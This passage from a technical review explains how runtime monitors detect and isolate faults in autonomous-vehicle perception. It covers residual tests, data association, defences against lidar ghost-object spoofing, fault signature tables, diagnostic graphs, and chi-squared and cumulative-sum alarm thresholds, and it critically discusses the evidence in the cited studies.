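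Rajamani and colleagues saw the same effect when they tried a cheap, noisy distance sensor as a check on the radar. They simulated the sensor by adding noise to recorded radar distances, then smoothed the result with a Kalman filter. While the minivan ahead kept an almost constant speed, the filter worked very well, because it used the truck's own speed and the truck caused most of the changes in distance. When the minivan changed speed, the filtered distance lagged almost as much as with a simple low-pass filter.

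They then designed a nonlinear filter that smooths heavily when the distance is steady and lightly when it is changing fast. In one test it kept the error within 4 m, while the low-pass filter's error reached 10 m. The cheap sensors they considered included a camera system, listed at $200 with poor resolution. For a learned detector today, the reverse arrangement is more useful, with the radar's range rate as an independent check on the camera.

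### Matching detections to objects

A lane network outputs one offset, but an object detector may output thirty vehicles and pedestrians in no fixed order. Before calculating a residual, the system must match new detections to known objects, a step called data association. A common method is to choose the detection nearest to the object's predicted position, if it lies within a set region around that position, called a gate.

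The unknown acceleration makes matching harder when detections are missing. Hard braking changes the target's position by 0.011 m after one frame, 1.1 m after half a second and 4.5 m after one second. Since 4.5 m is about the length of a car, the nearest detection in slow traffic may belong to a different vehicle.

Matching a measurement to the wrong vehicle can produce a large residual even when every measurement is correct. If the vehicle ahead changes lane and the radar begins to measure the next vehicle, the measured distance may jump by 20 m. Rajamani and colleagues mention this problem and recommend tracking several targets at once.

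Matching can also hide a perception error. Choosing the nearest detection favours small residuals, and a detection outside the gate produces no residual at all. Buerkle and colleagues point out that a large position error can look as if one object disappeared and another appeared. A monitor that checks only the residuals of matched objects would miss such large errors, so it also has to watch for unmatched objects and detections.

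### Objects with no past

An object that appears suddenly has no earlier position to compare with its current one, and that absence can help reveal some attacks. An attacker can fire laser pulses at a lidar to add false points to its scan and make a detector report a car that isn't there. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (You, Hau and Demetriou, 2021) tests a defence called 3D-TC2 against these ghost objects.

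Their method uses a second neural network, MotionNet, to predict from the previous 20 scans what each cell of an overhead map should now contain. If most of the cells under a detected car are not predicted to contain a vehicle, the system flags the car as a possible ghost. They inserted a ghost about 8 m ahead in each of 362 frames from nuScenes, one frame at a time, and tried two lidar detectors.

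The ghost cars fooled the detectors in 353 and 349 of the frames, and the check flagged 98% to 99% of these. It flagged only 57% and 47% of the ghost pedestrians. You et al. attribute the weaker results to MotionNet, which classifies pedestrians and cyclists much less accurately than vehicles. The reference in this check is another learned model, which makes its own errors, rather than a law of motion.

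They left attacks that last for several frames to future work. In such an attack the ghost has a history, and MotionNet's input scans contain it too. Zhang and colleagues consider such attacks feasible with existing techniques. In their analysis, tracking can turn intermittent false detections into a continuous track, and predicting where the ghost is heading can then make the car brake while the ghost is still some distance away.

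A child who steps out from between parked cars also has no earlier detections, so deleting a new object because it was flagged would be dangerous. The flag is a reason to check the object with another sensor.

*PhyScout* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) checks ghosts against the camera image without a neural network. The system finds keypoints (small distinctive spots such as corners) and calculates their positions in space by comparing successive frames. When the perception software reports an obstacle, the system assigns the reported distance to the keypoints inside the obstacle's outline and calculates where they should appear in the image. In a simulated attack, the keypoints behind a ghost belonged to distant kerbs, so the error between their calculated and actual image positions rose far above the threshold. Because the check compares the reported distance with the scene behind the reported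 obstacle, it depends less on how the object moves.

### Objects without a detection

A missed object is harder to check because a residual needs a measurement and the detector has supplied none. If the system detected the object earlier, it can check whether the object's track is still receiving detections. PhyScout uses this to search for hidden obstacles. It moves the last known outline forward using the object's earlier relative speed and searches there for the same keypoints. A small matching error means that the object is still in view, so the system raises an alarm if the detector reports nothing.

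The prediction is good only for a short time because the target may brake. The method also can't help with an object the detector has never reported.

Xu and colleagues tested the system with the driving software Apollo 7.0 in CARLA. They report that it detected every type of attack they tried, in under 100 ms on an ordinary processor. They altered the software's messages directly instead of attacking sensors, and chose the thresholds from repeated trials of the same attacks, so detecting every type is weaker evidence than it seems. Their threat model excludes very dim light and heavy fog.

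A monitor needs evidence from outside the detector's output to find an object that the detector has never reported. Buerkle's lidar grid provides some, since a pedestrian who reflects laser pulses occupies cells even if the network fails to detect them. *TRIM* (2026) instead describes a monitor that tracks the statistics of a lidar detector's internal activations over time.

*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) uses voting among several different perception networks. It compares their object lists within a safety zone around the car, whose size depends on speed, steering angle and braking distance. A majority of the networks must confirm each object. If their reports differ by more than set tolerances, the monitor raises a safety flag and keeps the inconsistent results out of the fused picture. The benefit depends on the networks making different mistakes. If two of three networks miss a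 pedestrian, the majority rule discards the third's correct report, and the pedestrian's safety then depends on how the car responds to the flag.

### Getting the other object's position from elsewhere

Vehicles can make their motion known to each other by transmitting it. Rajamani and colleagues describe a test in California with eight automated cars, each of which counted magnets buried along the lane and transmitted its position and speed. A misaligned grille repeatedly blocked the fifth car's radar, so its reading jumped between zero and the correct distance. A 6 m difference between the radar reading and the calculated gap triggered the fault detector, and the car dropped back to 15 m. Because the fault was real, it is better evidence than most of the injected ones. However, the method works only when the vehicle ahead also transmits.

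Another solution is to use fixed objects. Their acceleration is zero, so the car's own motion model is enough to predict how they should appear to move. Rajamani and colleagues considered a database of signs, buildings and barriers. On one Minnesota highway, they found stretches of up to 800 m, or 32 seconds of driving at 25 m/s, without a usable target.

In *Observer for Faulty Perception Correction in Autonomous Vehicles*, Omwansa, Meyer and colleagues (2020) also prefer stationary landmarks, because moving targets add uncertainty. Their observer compares a suspect sensor's readings with reference values from sensor fusion and identifies which of several sensor error models fits best. In five scenarios, it found the right model within a few samples.

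If a radar measures the distance to a signpost accurately, that is good evidence that it will measure the distance to a car accurately too. This inference is much weaker for a neural network, which may locate every signpost correctly and still miss a cyclist.

*Fault Diagnosis for the Perception Software in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Hu, General Motors, 2020) proposed a reference that includes the other road users. A world model holds the class, size and position of every nearby object, and the system calculates where each one should appear in the camera image. It then measures how well the detector's boxes overlap with the expected ones. This can reveal missed objects directly, since the list of expected objects does not depend on the detector.

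In one of the 50 test frames, the network detected only one of the five objects in view, which gave a false-negative score of 0.85. In another, it reported a potted plant that was not in the world model and missed the traffic signs. It could not have detected the signs, because its training data, PASCAL VOC, has no class for them. Hu chose not to train the network further so that it would make errors.

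Hu built the world model by labelling the test images and treated it as the truth, so the experiment shows that the comparison works when the reference is perfect. On the road, the information in the world model would have to come from detailed maps, roadside equipment and other vehicles. For moving objects, the check would then depend on communication, a dependence that the Minnesota study identified in 2001.

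*Physics-Based Plausibility Assessment of AI-Predicted Vehicle Parameters for Automotive Radar* (2026) checks a network's detections against reflections measured by the car's own radar. It uses the position, size and heading that the network predicts for a vehicle to calculate the pattern of reflections the vehicle should produce, then measures how far the actual reflections are from that pattern. The test works on a single frame, so it doesn't require matching the vehicle to earlier frames or assuming how the other driver will behave. It can also reveal a constant position error if the error is large compared with the radar's uncertainty. But like the residuals, it can't reveal an object that the network has missed.

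## Finding which component is at fault

A residual shows that something is wrong, but the fault could be in any measurement in its equation or in the equation itself. Isolation, which means working out which component is at fault, takes several residuals that contain different measurements, because a fault then affects some residuals and not others.

Each structured residual is designed not to respond to certain faults, so the set of residuals that do respond, called the fault's signature, indicates which fault occurred. Directional residuals also use the sizes of the responses. They treat all the residuals as one vector and give each fault its own fixed direction, so a larger fault lengthens the vector without changing its direction. Beard's detection filter was an early design of this kind.

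### Signatures for camera, gyro, wheels and lidar

The lane example already has two residuals. Adding the steering angle and a lidar localiser gives two more:

r1 = e(k+1) − e(k) − v dt ψ(k)

r2 = ψ(k+1) − ψ(k) − dt (ω(k) − v κ(k))

r3 = ω(k) − v δ(k) / L

r4 = s(k) − v dt

Here δ is the angle of the front wheels, L is the wheelbase (about 3 m), and s is the forward distance that the lidar reports between two frames. The curvature κ comes from a stored map. The formula for r3 applies to gentle, steady turns in a car that neither understeers nor oversteers. The table shows which residuals each fault affects.

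| Fault | r1: camera offset against heading | r2: camera heading against yaw rate | r3: yaw rate against steering | r4: lidar against wheel speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera offset drifts | Yes | No | No | No |
| Camera heading wrong by a constant | Yes | Only at onset | No | No |
| Gyro bias | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Wheel speed too high, straight road, no heading error | No | No | No | Yes |
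| Wheel speed too high, bend | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lidar reports too little distance | No | No | No | Yes |

The two camera faults look alike after onset, but either way the camera is at fault. The wheel-speed fault is harder to isolate. Speed appears in all four equations, but r1 multiplies it by the heading error, r2 by the curvature and r3 by the steering angle. On a straight road with the car parallel to its lane, all three are zero, so a wrong speed disturbs only r4, as a lidar fault does.

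A bend makes it possible to tell a wheel-speed error from a lidar error, but slowly. If the wheels read 5% high at 25 m/s on a bend of 600 m radius, and each lidar position has a standard deviation of 0.1 m, r4 reaches 1.25 m after one second, about nine standard deviations. Over the same second, r2 shifts by only 0.002 rad, against noise of 0.007 rad. Even with a perfect gyro and map, r2 takes about ten seconds to reach three standard deviations. The monitor can therefore detect almost at once that the wheels and the lidar disagree, but it needs another 200 m or so of bend to identify which is wrong.

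The steering residual doesn't help much here, because an error of 0.014 degrees in the front wheel angle would shift it by the same amount, and few cars have their steering aligned that precisely.

A "No" in the table is therefore useful only when the fault is large enough to have shown up in the other residuals. A gyro bias of 0.01 rad/s might push r3 over its threshold while the one-second sum of r2 reaches only 1.4 standard deviations. Only r3 would then be above its threshold, which is the same pattern a faulty steering sensor produces.

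The table also assumes one fault at a time. On a bend, a gyro fault together with a lidar fault disturbs r2, r3 and r4, which is also the signature of a wheel-speed fault. The ratio of the shifts in r2 and r4 can help distinguish the two cases. A speed error always shifts r2 by −κ times its shift in r4, whereas two unrelated faults would match that ratio only by coincidence.

### When the curvature comes from the same camera

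Without a map, the network may have to supply the curvature as well. If f_ψ is the error in its heading and f_κ the error in its curvature, the camera's total effect on r2 is

f_ψ(k+1) − f_ψ(k) + v dt f_κ(k)

The two errors cancel on the curved seam described earlier, but when they don't, r2 may implicate the wrong component. Suppose the network reports the correct heading but zero curvature on a left-hand bend of 600 m radius. Then r2 shifts by −0.042 rad every second, and a gyro reading 0.042 rad/s too high would cause the same shift. Only r3 can distinguish the two faults, because it uses the gyro but not the camera. r3 is least reliable on wet roads, so a fault detected there could lead a workshop to replace a good gyro.

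A curved tunnel is worse. Suppose the lidar underestimates the distance travelled along the smooth walls by 5%, while the network, in poor light, overestimates the curvature by 5%. Both r2 and r4 then shift exactly as they would if the wheel-speed sensor read 5% high, including the ratio between the shifts. The evidence therefore points to the wheel-speed sensor, even though it is working. The only sign of the mistake is that r3 has not shifted by the equivalent of 0.014 degrees of steering, as it would if the wheel-speed sensor were at fault.

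An engineer can avoid some of this by listing curvature as a camera output in the table. The table then correctly shows that r2 alone can't separate the camera from the gyro.

### Banks of observers

A bank of observers is a set of observers that run in parallel, each using a different selection of sensors. In one common arrangement, each observer leaves out a different sensor. When a sensor fails, the residuals stay small in the observer that leaves it out, but not in the others. Each observer must be able to estimate the state from the sensors it has. In the lane example, only the camera measures the offset, so no observer can check the offset independently.

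Hsiao and Tomizuka's *Observer-based Sensor Fault Detection and Identification with Application to Vehicle Lateral Control* uses a car with more suitable sensors. The car follows magnets buried every 1.2 m along the lane centre, and has one set of magnetometers under the front bumper and another under the rear. If the front set reads 0.1 m to the left and the rear set reads zero, the car may be at an angle or either set may be wrong, and comparing the two readings at one instant can't show which explanation is correct.

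The steering angle and a model of how the car responds to it supply the missing information. With these, either magnetometer set is enough to estimate the car's whole sideways motion, so Hsiao and Tomizuka ran one observer on each set. When a fault appears, the system gradually replaces the bad reading with an estimate from the observer that uses the other set, so the lane-keeping controller can carry on unchanged.

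This replacement links the observers, so a fault in either sensor set disturbs both, but by different amounts. The larger residual does not necessarily belong to the faulty sensor. Hsiao and Tomizuka therefore filtered the residuals to make their sizes comparable and worked out which pair to compare in each situation.

In a simulation, the car travelled at 10 m/s. Disconnecting the front set made its reading fall to zero, which was nearly correct because the car was already centred. The monitor took about three seconds to detect the fault, and the car stayed within 15 cm of the centre. When the rear reading was held at its maximum of 0.5, the monitor detected the fault immediately.

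They assumed a straight road and a single, abrupt fault. The abruptness matters because, as in the lane example, an observer fed a constant offset error eventually settles on an estimate that the car is off-centre. Each observer's estimate then matches its own sensor and conflicts with the other observer's, and the steady readings don't show which is right. A network whose offset drifts slowly could lead to the same state without a clear onset.

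### Faults that enter by the same route

The usual way to build a structured residual is to treat every fault except one as an unknown disturbance and cancel it. van der Ploeg, Alirezaei and colleagues (2020), in *Multiple Faults Estimation in Dynamical Systems*, studied a case where this can't work. An automated car's steering may have a constant offset f_a, and it may also have lost some of its effect, which they describe by a factor f_m. If u is the intended steering angle, the total error is

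f_a + f_m u

Both faults act on the car through the front wheels, so cancelling one cancels the other. A linear residual can only follow their sum.

They first estimate the sum and then split it by regression. Over a window of recent samples, they fit a straight line to the estimated total error plotted against u. The slope gives f_m and the intercept gives f_a. If the steering angle has not changed during the window, every point has the same value of u and any number of lines fit equally well. Van der Ploeg and colleagues show that separation is then impossible in theory, and their bound on the estimation error grows as the variation in u shrinks.

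The estimated error lags behind the real one, so van der Ploeg and colleagues pass the steering signal through the same filter to make the two line up. If both faults are constant, the remaining error then decays exponentially. They tested the method on simulated lane keeping with slowly developing faults and report that the actual errors were close to the theoretical bounds.

The same ambiguity occurs in perception. Suppose radar measures 50 m to a van and the network reports 45 m. The network may be reporting every distance 10% too short, or it may be subtracting 5 m. The two errors look identical while the gap stays constant. If the gap closes to 20 m, the network will report 18 m with the first error and 15 m with the second.

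### Diagnostic graphs

A signature table becomes hard to read when a system has dozens of possible faults and several can occur together. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2020) adapted a theory from the late 1960s, about computers whose processors test one another, to self-driving cars. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) developed it further and tested several ways of using it.

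A diagnostic graph connects failure modes to tests. A failure mode is a particular way of being wrong, such as missing an obstacle in the camera's output. Each test either passes or fails, and its scope is the set of failure modes it checks. A residual with a threshold is one such test, and its scope is the set of faults marked "Yes" in its column.

The simplest method is to find the smallest set of failure modes that would explain every failed test. If the camera's obstacles disagree with both the lidar's and the fused list, one wrong camera output would explain both failures. Otherwise, the lidar and the fused list must both be wrong.

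A system is κ-diagnosable if this reasoning always finds the right faults when there are at most κ of them. This requires that no two different sets of up to κ faults can produce the same test results. On a straight road, the four residuals above don't meet this requirement even for κ = 1, because a wheel fault and a lidar fault can produce the same results. On a bend, they can identify any single faulty component if the fault is large enough to trigger every residual it disturbs, but they can't identify every pair of faulty components.

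Checking every possible set takes too long in a large system. There is a shortcut when each test compares two failure modes and always fails if exactly one of them is present. With N failure modes, the system is κ-diagnosable if

- κ is at most (N − 1)/2;
- every failure mode is in the scope of at least κ tests;
- for every whole number q from 0 to κ − 1, and every group of N − 2κ + q failure modes, more than q failure modes outside the group share a test with one inside it.

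The first condition is the majority-voting rule. With two sensors κ is 0, and with three it can be 1. The 2020 paper also proves that adding tests, including tests that compare successive moments, never makes a system less diagnosable.

Antonante and colleagues applied the method to obstacle detection in the driving software Apollo 7, running in the LGSVL simulator. Their graph had 16 failure modes, spread over camera, lidar and radar detectors and the module that fuses them, and 18 tests that compared the outputs in pairs. How many faults the theory covers depends on how well the tests behave:

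| Assumption about a test | Faults covered |
|---|---|
| It fails whenever anything in its scope is wrong | 5 |
| It may pass if everything in its scope is wrong | 3 |
| It may pass if anything in its scope is wrong | 0 |

Two detectors that miss the same pedestrian will agree, so the first assumption does not hold. A residual with a threshold satisfies only the last assumption, because a small fault can stay below the threshold. The smallest-explanation method in the experiments also relies on the last assumption, so the guarantee did not apply to its results.

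Their best method overall was a factor graph, which learns from examples how often each test misses a fault or gives a false alarm, then searches for the most probable combination of faults. They compared it with two simple rules. One marks everything in a failed test's scope as faulty, and the other marks only the sensor the designer ranked as less reliable. The table shows how often each method classified a failure mode correctly.

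| Method | All failure modes | Outputs | Modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor graph | 93.3% | 96.7% | 83.0% |
| Less reliable sensor | 92.4% | 94.7% | 85.6% |
| Smallest explanation | 91.1% | 93.7% | 83.2% |
| Everything in scope | 84.9% | 89.1% | 72.1% |

The factor graph made only 24 more correct judgements than the reliability ranking, out of 2,640, so most of the benefit seems to come from knowing in advance which sensor tends to be wrong. The accuracy figures are also higher than the factor graph's recall of 67%, which means it missed a third of the faults. Both simple rules did better at the easier task of noticing that something was wrong, scoring 89% against the factor graph's 77%, because the factor graph sometimes explained a failed test as a false alarm. A car might sensibly use a simple rule to detect a fault and a factor graph to find its cause.

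In a separate scenario, the camera failed to detect a deer crossing the road. The radar detected it, and the monitor identified the camera's mistake 7.2 seconds before the collision, more than the 1.4 seconds the car needed to stop. However, the deer was outside the radar's view for a few metres, and the camera and lidar both missed it there, so the tests passed and the alarm stopped.

None of the 18 tests used a model of the car's own motion. Such a test would be easy to add, and Antonante and colleagues give the example of checking whether the vehicle could have moved the way a lidar estimates it did. The scores are evidence for the reasoning method, but they are little evidence of how well motion residuals would work in it.

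### Predicting what each fault would look like

A diagnostic graph reduces each test to a pass or a failure. Han and colleagues keep the numerical result and compare it with the result each suspected fault would have produced. They call this counterfactual reasoning because it involves working out, for example, what the test would have shown if the lens had been broken.

Their tests measure the health of the perception system from its intermediate outputs. Examples are the number of distinctive points found in an image, its sharpness, and the number of points that have not moved since the last frame. For each fault on a list, the system uses the vehicle's estimated state and planned control input to predict a probability distribution for the test results. It then updates its belief w_i in each fault by Bayes' rule:

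new w_i = w_i p_i / (w_1 p_1 + … + w_M p_M)

where p_i is the probability density of the observed results under fault i. Suppose a broken lens and a fast-moving scene start out equally likely. If the results are four times as probable with a broken lens, belief in the lens rises from 50% to 80%. A second, independent result of the same strength raises it to 94%.

Sometimes the faults on the list would produce almost the same results, so waiting doesn't help distinguish them. The active version of the method then changes the vehicle's motion. It searches for the control input that would make the predicted distributions differ as much as possible from each other and from the healthy case. The search gives more weight to faults that already seem likely and penalizes inputs that take the vehicle too far from its planned path.

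Han and colleagues tested this on a simulated spacecraft with one camera, flying around a model of the asteroid Apophis. The faults were an unwanted rotation of the camera, a broken lens that filled part of the image with random pixels, and a stretch of the asteroid with few visible features. Every method, including fixed thresholds and random manoeuvres, identified severe versions of these faults within 0.4 seconds. Only the active method succeeded on mild versions, where the passive version failed to recognise the rotation.

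Simple thresholds did just as well on severe faults, so the added complexity is justified only if it helps with mild ones. The evidence that it does is thin, because each predicted distribution came from only 30 simulated scenarios and the pipeline, as described, locates known points on the asteroid by geometry, without a neural network.

A car has less freedom to manoeuvre than a spacecraft, and manoeuvres only help with some faults. Steering cannot reveal a constant error in the lane offset, as explained earlier, but it can help reveal a wheel-speed error, because the equations multiply that error by curvature and steering angle. Changing the torque on the wheels can help too. Easing off the throttle is much safer than swerving when the lane's position is in doubt, and it can help distinguish wheel slip from a lidar error. If the driven wheels are slipping, their speed should come back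 into line with the lidar, whereas a lidar that is underestimating the distance travelled will continue to do so.

### Failures that are not on the list

Han and colleagues assume that only one fault is present at any time, which is doubtful on the road because heavy rain can degrade a camera and a lidar together. Someone also has to list the possible faults and predict the test results for each, which they can't do for a fault they haven't thought of.

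Bayes' rule can't show that a failure is missing from the list of faults, because the beliefs in the listed faults always add up to one. If a new kind of failure produces results with a probability density of 0.001 under one fault and 0.0001 under another, belief in the first rises from 50% to 91%, although neither fits. A system that uses this method should also check how well the most probable fault explains the results.

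Antonante and colleagues answer that a designer can always add an "unknown" failure mode, so having a list is not a real restriction. That works reasonably well in their graph, because a test that compares two positions will fail if one of them is wrong, whatever the cause. It works less well for Han's method, which needs a predicted distribution for every failure mode on the list. An engineer could give the unknown fault a very broad distribution, but would have to guess its width, which would determine how often the system chose that fault.

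Listing possible faults by output instead of by cause avoids much of the problem. A lane network outputs an offset, a heading and perhaps a curvature, so that list is complete. If the heading is known to be wrong, the car can stop relying on it even if the cause is unknown. The cause still matters for preventing future failures, but a recorded image of the road is likely to be more useful for finding it than any residual.

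## Alarm thresholds and the error statistics they assume

The examples so far have treated a residual as large when it moved several standard deviations from zero. A monitor needs a fixed threshold, and engineers usually choose it by deciding how many false alarms they can tolerate. Converting that number into a threshold relies on the second premise, that healthy errors have known statistics. The standard tests assume that the errors follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, have a known covariance and are independent from frame to frame. A gyro's manufacturer can check these assumptions on a test bench, but a lane network's errors may violate all three on an ordinary drive.

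### The chi-squared test

The lane network reports two numbers per frame, so its innovation ν has two parts in different units. The normalised innovation squared combines them into one number without units:

q = νᵀ S⁻¹ ν

S is the innovation covariance from the Kalman filter. If the offset and heading innovations are uncorrelated, q is the sum of their squares, with each innovation measured in its own standard deviations. For example, an offset innovation of 0.15 m is 2.6 standard deviations, so if the heading innovation is two standard deviations, q = 6.6 + 4 = 10.6.

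If the innovations are Gaussian with mean zero and covariance S, q follows a chi-squared distribution, which describes the sum of several squared, independent standard Gaussian variables. The number of variables in the sum, called the degrees of freedom, equals the number of outputs. With two outputs, the chance that a healthy frame exceeds a threshold t is

P(q > t) = exp(−t/2)

For a false-alarm rate of 1%, the threshold t is −2 ln 0.01 = 9.21. The example frame would raise an alarm, although neither part reaches three standard deviations on its own. The same test works on parity residuals, with their covariance in place of S.

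A false alarm rate of 1% per frame is far too high for a car. At 20 Hz, an hour contains 72,000 frames, so the driver would get 720 false alarms. One false alarm an hour requires a rate of about 0.0014% per frame, which raises the threshold to 22.4. The square root of the threshold, which is the limit in standard deviations, rises from 3.0 to 4.7.

A sudden error of 0.3 m in the reported offset moves the innovation by 5.1 standard deviations. Raising the threshold from 9.21 to 22.4 increases the chance of missing this error in the first frame from about 1% to about 30%. The filter then begins to follow the wrong reports, so later frames are less likely to reveal the error.

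An engineer could instead keep the threshold at 9.21 and raise an alarm only after three frames in a row exceed it. If the frames are independent, the false-alarm rate falls to one in a million, or about one every 14 hours, and detection takes an extra 0.1 s. But this rule can miss one-frame jumps, and the false-alarm calculation doesn't hold if errors in a healthy system persist from frame to frame.

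### The cumulative-sum test

A chi-squared test on a single frame takes no account of earlier frames, so it is poor at finding small errors that last. The cumulative-sum test, which statisticians developed in the 1950s for factory quality control, adds up the evidence. If s(k) is the offset innovation in standard deviations, the running sum is

g(k) = max(0, g(k−1) + s(k) − d)

The monitor raises an alarm when g exceeds a threshold h. The allowance d pulls g back towards zero while the sensor is healthy, and engineers usually set it to half the smallest shift they want to detect. A second sum with the sign of s reversed detects shifts in the other direction.

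The table compares the cumulative sum test with a single-frame limit for shifts in one direction. Both settings give about one false alarm an hour if the innovations are Gaussian and independent. The cumulative sum uses d = 0.25 and h = 17, and the single-frame limit is 4.2 standard deviations.

| Lasting shift, in standard deviations | Average time to alarm, single frames | Average time to alarm, cumulative sum |
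|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.5 min | 3.2 s |
| 1 | 70 s | 1.2 s |
| 2 | 3.5 s | 0.5 s |
| 5 | 0.06 s | 0.2 s |

The single-frame test is faster only for large errors, so it makes sense to run both.

The cumulative sum also detects the slow error that passed through the gate in the Kalman filter example. That error kept the offset innovation at 0.05 m, or 0.86 standard deviations, in every frame, which is too small for any single-frame test to detect. The cumulative sum raises an alarm after 1.4 s, but by then the estimate has moved by 0.37 m, so the car may already be well off-centre.

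The test relies on a lasting shift in the innovation. Once the filter has adapted to a constant lane-offset error, the innovation averages zero again, and the sum falls at a rate of d per frame.

### When the assumed covariance is wrong

With two outputs, if the true variance of the innovations is c times the assumed variance, a false-alarm rate of α becomes α^(1/c). A test designed for a 1% false-alarm rate therefore has a 10% rate when the true variance is twice the assumed variance.

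| True variance divided by assumed variance | False alarms per hour, threshold 9.21 | False alarms per hour, threshold 22.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 720 | 1 |
| 1.44 (standard deviation 20% larger) | 2,900 | 30 |
| 2 | 7,200 | 270 |
| 4 (standard deviation doubled) | 23,000 | 4,400 |

Underestimating the standard deviation of the residual raises the false alarm rate by a much larger factor when the threshold is strict. An engineer who wants one false alarm an hour has to know the standard deviation to within a few per cent. Assuming too large a covariance avoids false alarms but makes real faults harder to detect.

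Since a network's scatter changes with the scene, one answer is to have the network estimate its own uncertainty for each image. Besides each coordinate, it outputs a standard deviation σ, and training minimises

½ (error/σ)² + ln σ

The first term penalises errors that are large compared with σ, and the second penalises a large σ. Over many similar images, the total is lowest when σ² equals the mean squared error.

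These estimates are useful only if they are calibrated, so that, for example, 90% of the true values lie within the 90% ranges. Küppers (2023), in *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection*, found that common object detectors tend to be miscalibrated in both their class confidence and their estimates of location uncertainty. Correcting the estimates after training significantly improved object tracking.

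Even a well-calibrated network poses a problem, because the test scales the network's errors by the uncertainty the network itself reports. Suppose the lane network reports an offset that is wrong by 0.3 m, with a standard deviation of 0.3 m. The innovation is then only about one standard deviation, and the test passes. This does little harm in one frame, because the Kalman gain also falls to about 0.01 and the estimate moves by only 3 mm. But if the error persists for many frames, the estimate gradually drifts toward the wrong offset without triggering an alarm.

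### Runway corners with predicted uncertainty

*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) combines a chi-squared residual test with a network that locates the four corners of a runway in a camera image and gives a standard deviation for each of the eight coordinates. A solver finds the aircraft position and orientation that best fit the corners, giving more weight to the more certain ones. It then calculates where the corners should appear from that position and orientation.

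The residual is the difference between the predicted and recalculated corners. Fitting six unknowns to eight coordinates leaves two degrees of freedom, so the same exponential formula applies. The method comes from satellite navigation, where receivers use it to find a satellite whose measured distance is inconsistent with the others.

They trained the network on 10,093 images and tested it on 1,261. The version they used for the residual test had an average error of 0.8 pixels. Its standard deviations were slightly too small, and they suggest increasing them by about 20% for safety-critical use. If the standard deviations of all the innovations were too small by that factor, a test designed for 1% false alarms would give about 4%, as the table above shows.

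On healthy predictions, the test statistic closely followed the theoretical distribution. Valentin and colleagues then took a mistake the network had made on one image, where it put the far end of the runway 184 m from its true position, and applied the same displacement to all the test images. The resulting statistics were clearly separate from the healthy ones. Geometry can therefore reveal a large mistake without a second sensor, but the experiment doesn't show how often the network makes such mistakes or how small a mistake the test can detect.

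Two details in the paper could mislead someone who builds the system. The published algorithm rejects an image if the height of the chi-squared curve is above a limit. The curve is highest for the best fits, so this would reject good predictions. The accompanying text describes the correct test, which rejects an image when the statistic exceeds a threshold. The paper also recommends erring towards large standard deviations to keep the test sensitive to failures. Larger standard deviations are the cautious choice for the position estimate, but they make the test less sensitive, as the paper correctly explains just before making the recommendation.

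The test also requires the corner errors to be independent. If the network shifts all four corners by the same few pixels, the residual stays small because an aircraft pointing in a slightly different direction would produce almost the same image. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that detection worsens as the pixel errors become more correlated, and that perfectly correlated errors are undetectable.

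In a follow-up paper, *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, Beyer Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026) ask how wrong the position could be when the test passes. They set the threshold from a tolerable false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, which at 20 Hz would be one false alarm every 83 minutes. They also limit the risk of an undetected position error larger than the protection level to 1 in 100,000, and assume that each corner prediction is faulty with a probability of 1 in 10,000. From these figures they calculate the share of faults the test may miss, which is about 1.2% for four corners.

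The protection level for each direction is then

PL = g λ + k σ

The first term covers an undetected fault. λ is the size of fault, measured by its effect on the residual, that the test misses with the permitted probability. With four corners, λ is about seven standard deviations. The slope g is the position error per unit of residual for the most harmful fault in a single corner. The second term covers ordinary noise, where σ is the standard deviation of the position estimate and k comes from the Gaussian distribution.

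The simulated camera was 1 km from a runway 3 km long and 50 m wide, with one pixel of Gaussian noise in each coordinate. Forward distance was by far the hardest to protect.

| Points located on the runway | Protection level for forward distance, 1 km away |
|---|---|
| 4 | More than 400 m |
| 20 | About 32 m |
| 30 | Less than 26 m |

The four-corner system can therefore pass its own test even when its position estimate is wrong by hundreds of metres. When the camera views the corners from straight ahead, moving forwards and tilting the nose change the image in nearly the same way. If another instrument supplies the orientation, the protection levels fall by roughly a factor of ten. At 2 km, the protection level for forward distance drops from more than 700 m to less than 140 m.

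Additional points help, but the figures depend on the assumed fault rate. Beyer Bruvik and colleagues note that satellite operators have historical records of failures, while nobody has a comparable record for a network's keypoints. They also treat faults in different corners as independent, which makes a double fault extremely rare. Yet a network that mistakes another marking for the end of the runway gets two corners wrong at once, as in the 184 m example. Covering every pair of faulty points requires at least five points, and an engineer would have to measure how often pairs fail together.

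### Errors that persist from frame to frame

A network's errors tend to persist because successive images are similar, which raises the false-alarm rate of any test that relies on averaging. If the errors were independent, the one-second sum of r1 would have a standard deviation of 0.076 m, so a three-sigma threshold would be 0.228 m, and the sum should exceed it 0.27% of the time when the network is healthy.

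If the heading error stays constant for the whole second, the standard deviation is 0.144 m, so the same threshold is only 1.6 standard deviations and the false-alarm rate rises to about 11%. An hour contains 3,600 separate one-second windows, so about 400 of them would have a false alarm, up from about 10. A calibration test on single images would not reveal the problem, because the scatter in each frame hasn't changed.

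A cumulative sum is even more vulnerable to correlated innovations. If each innovation has a correlation of 0.9 with the one before, settings that gave one false alarm an hour would produce false alarms seconds apart. Waiting for three consecutive frames above the threshold also offers little protection, because one bad frame makes the next two likely to be bad.

Persistent errors can also make an ordinary innovation test less likely to raise an alarm. A Kalman filter follows slowly changing errors, so the innovations become smaller than their predicted covariance S implies. The test then passes even though the estimate is less accurate than the filter's covariance P indicates.

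Object detectors show a similar effect when they miss an object or report one that isn't there. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, give an example from KITTI, a public collection of recorded drives. A lidar detector lost a distant car for three frames, probably because the car was far away and its black surface absorbed the laser light. Before that, a tracker might have been 99.9% sure that the car existed. If the detector misses a real car 5% of the time and each miss is independent, three misses reduce this probability to

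0.05³ × 0.999 / (0.05³ × 0.999 + 0.001) = 0.11

In a model where misses tend to continue, three misses in a row are much less surprising, and the probability is still 0.875. The car was there, and the detector found it again in the next frame.

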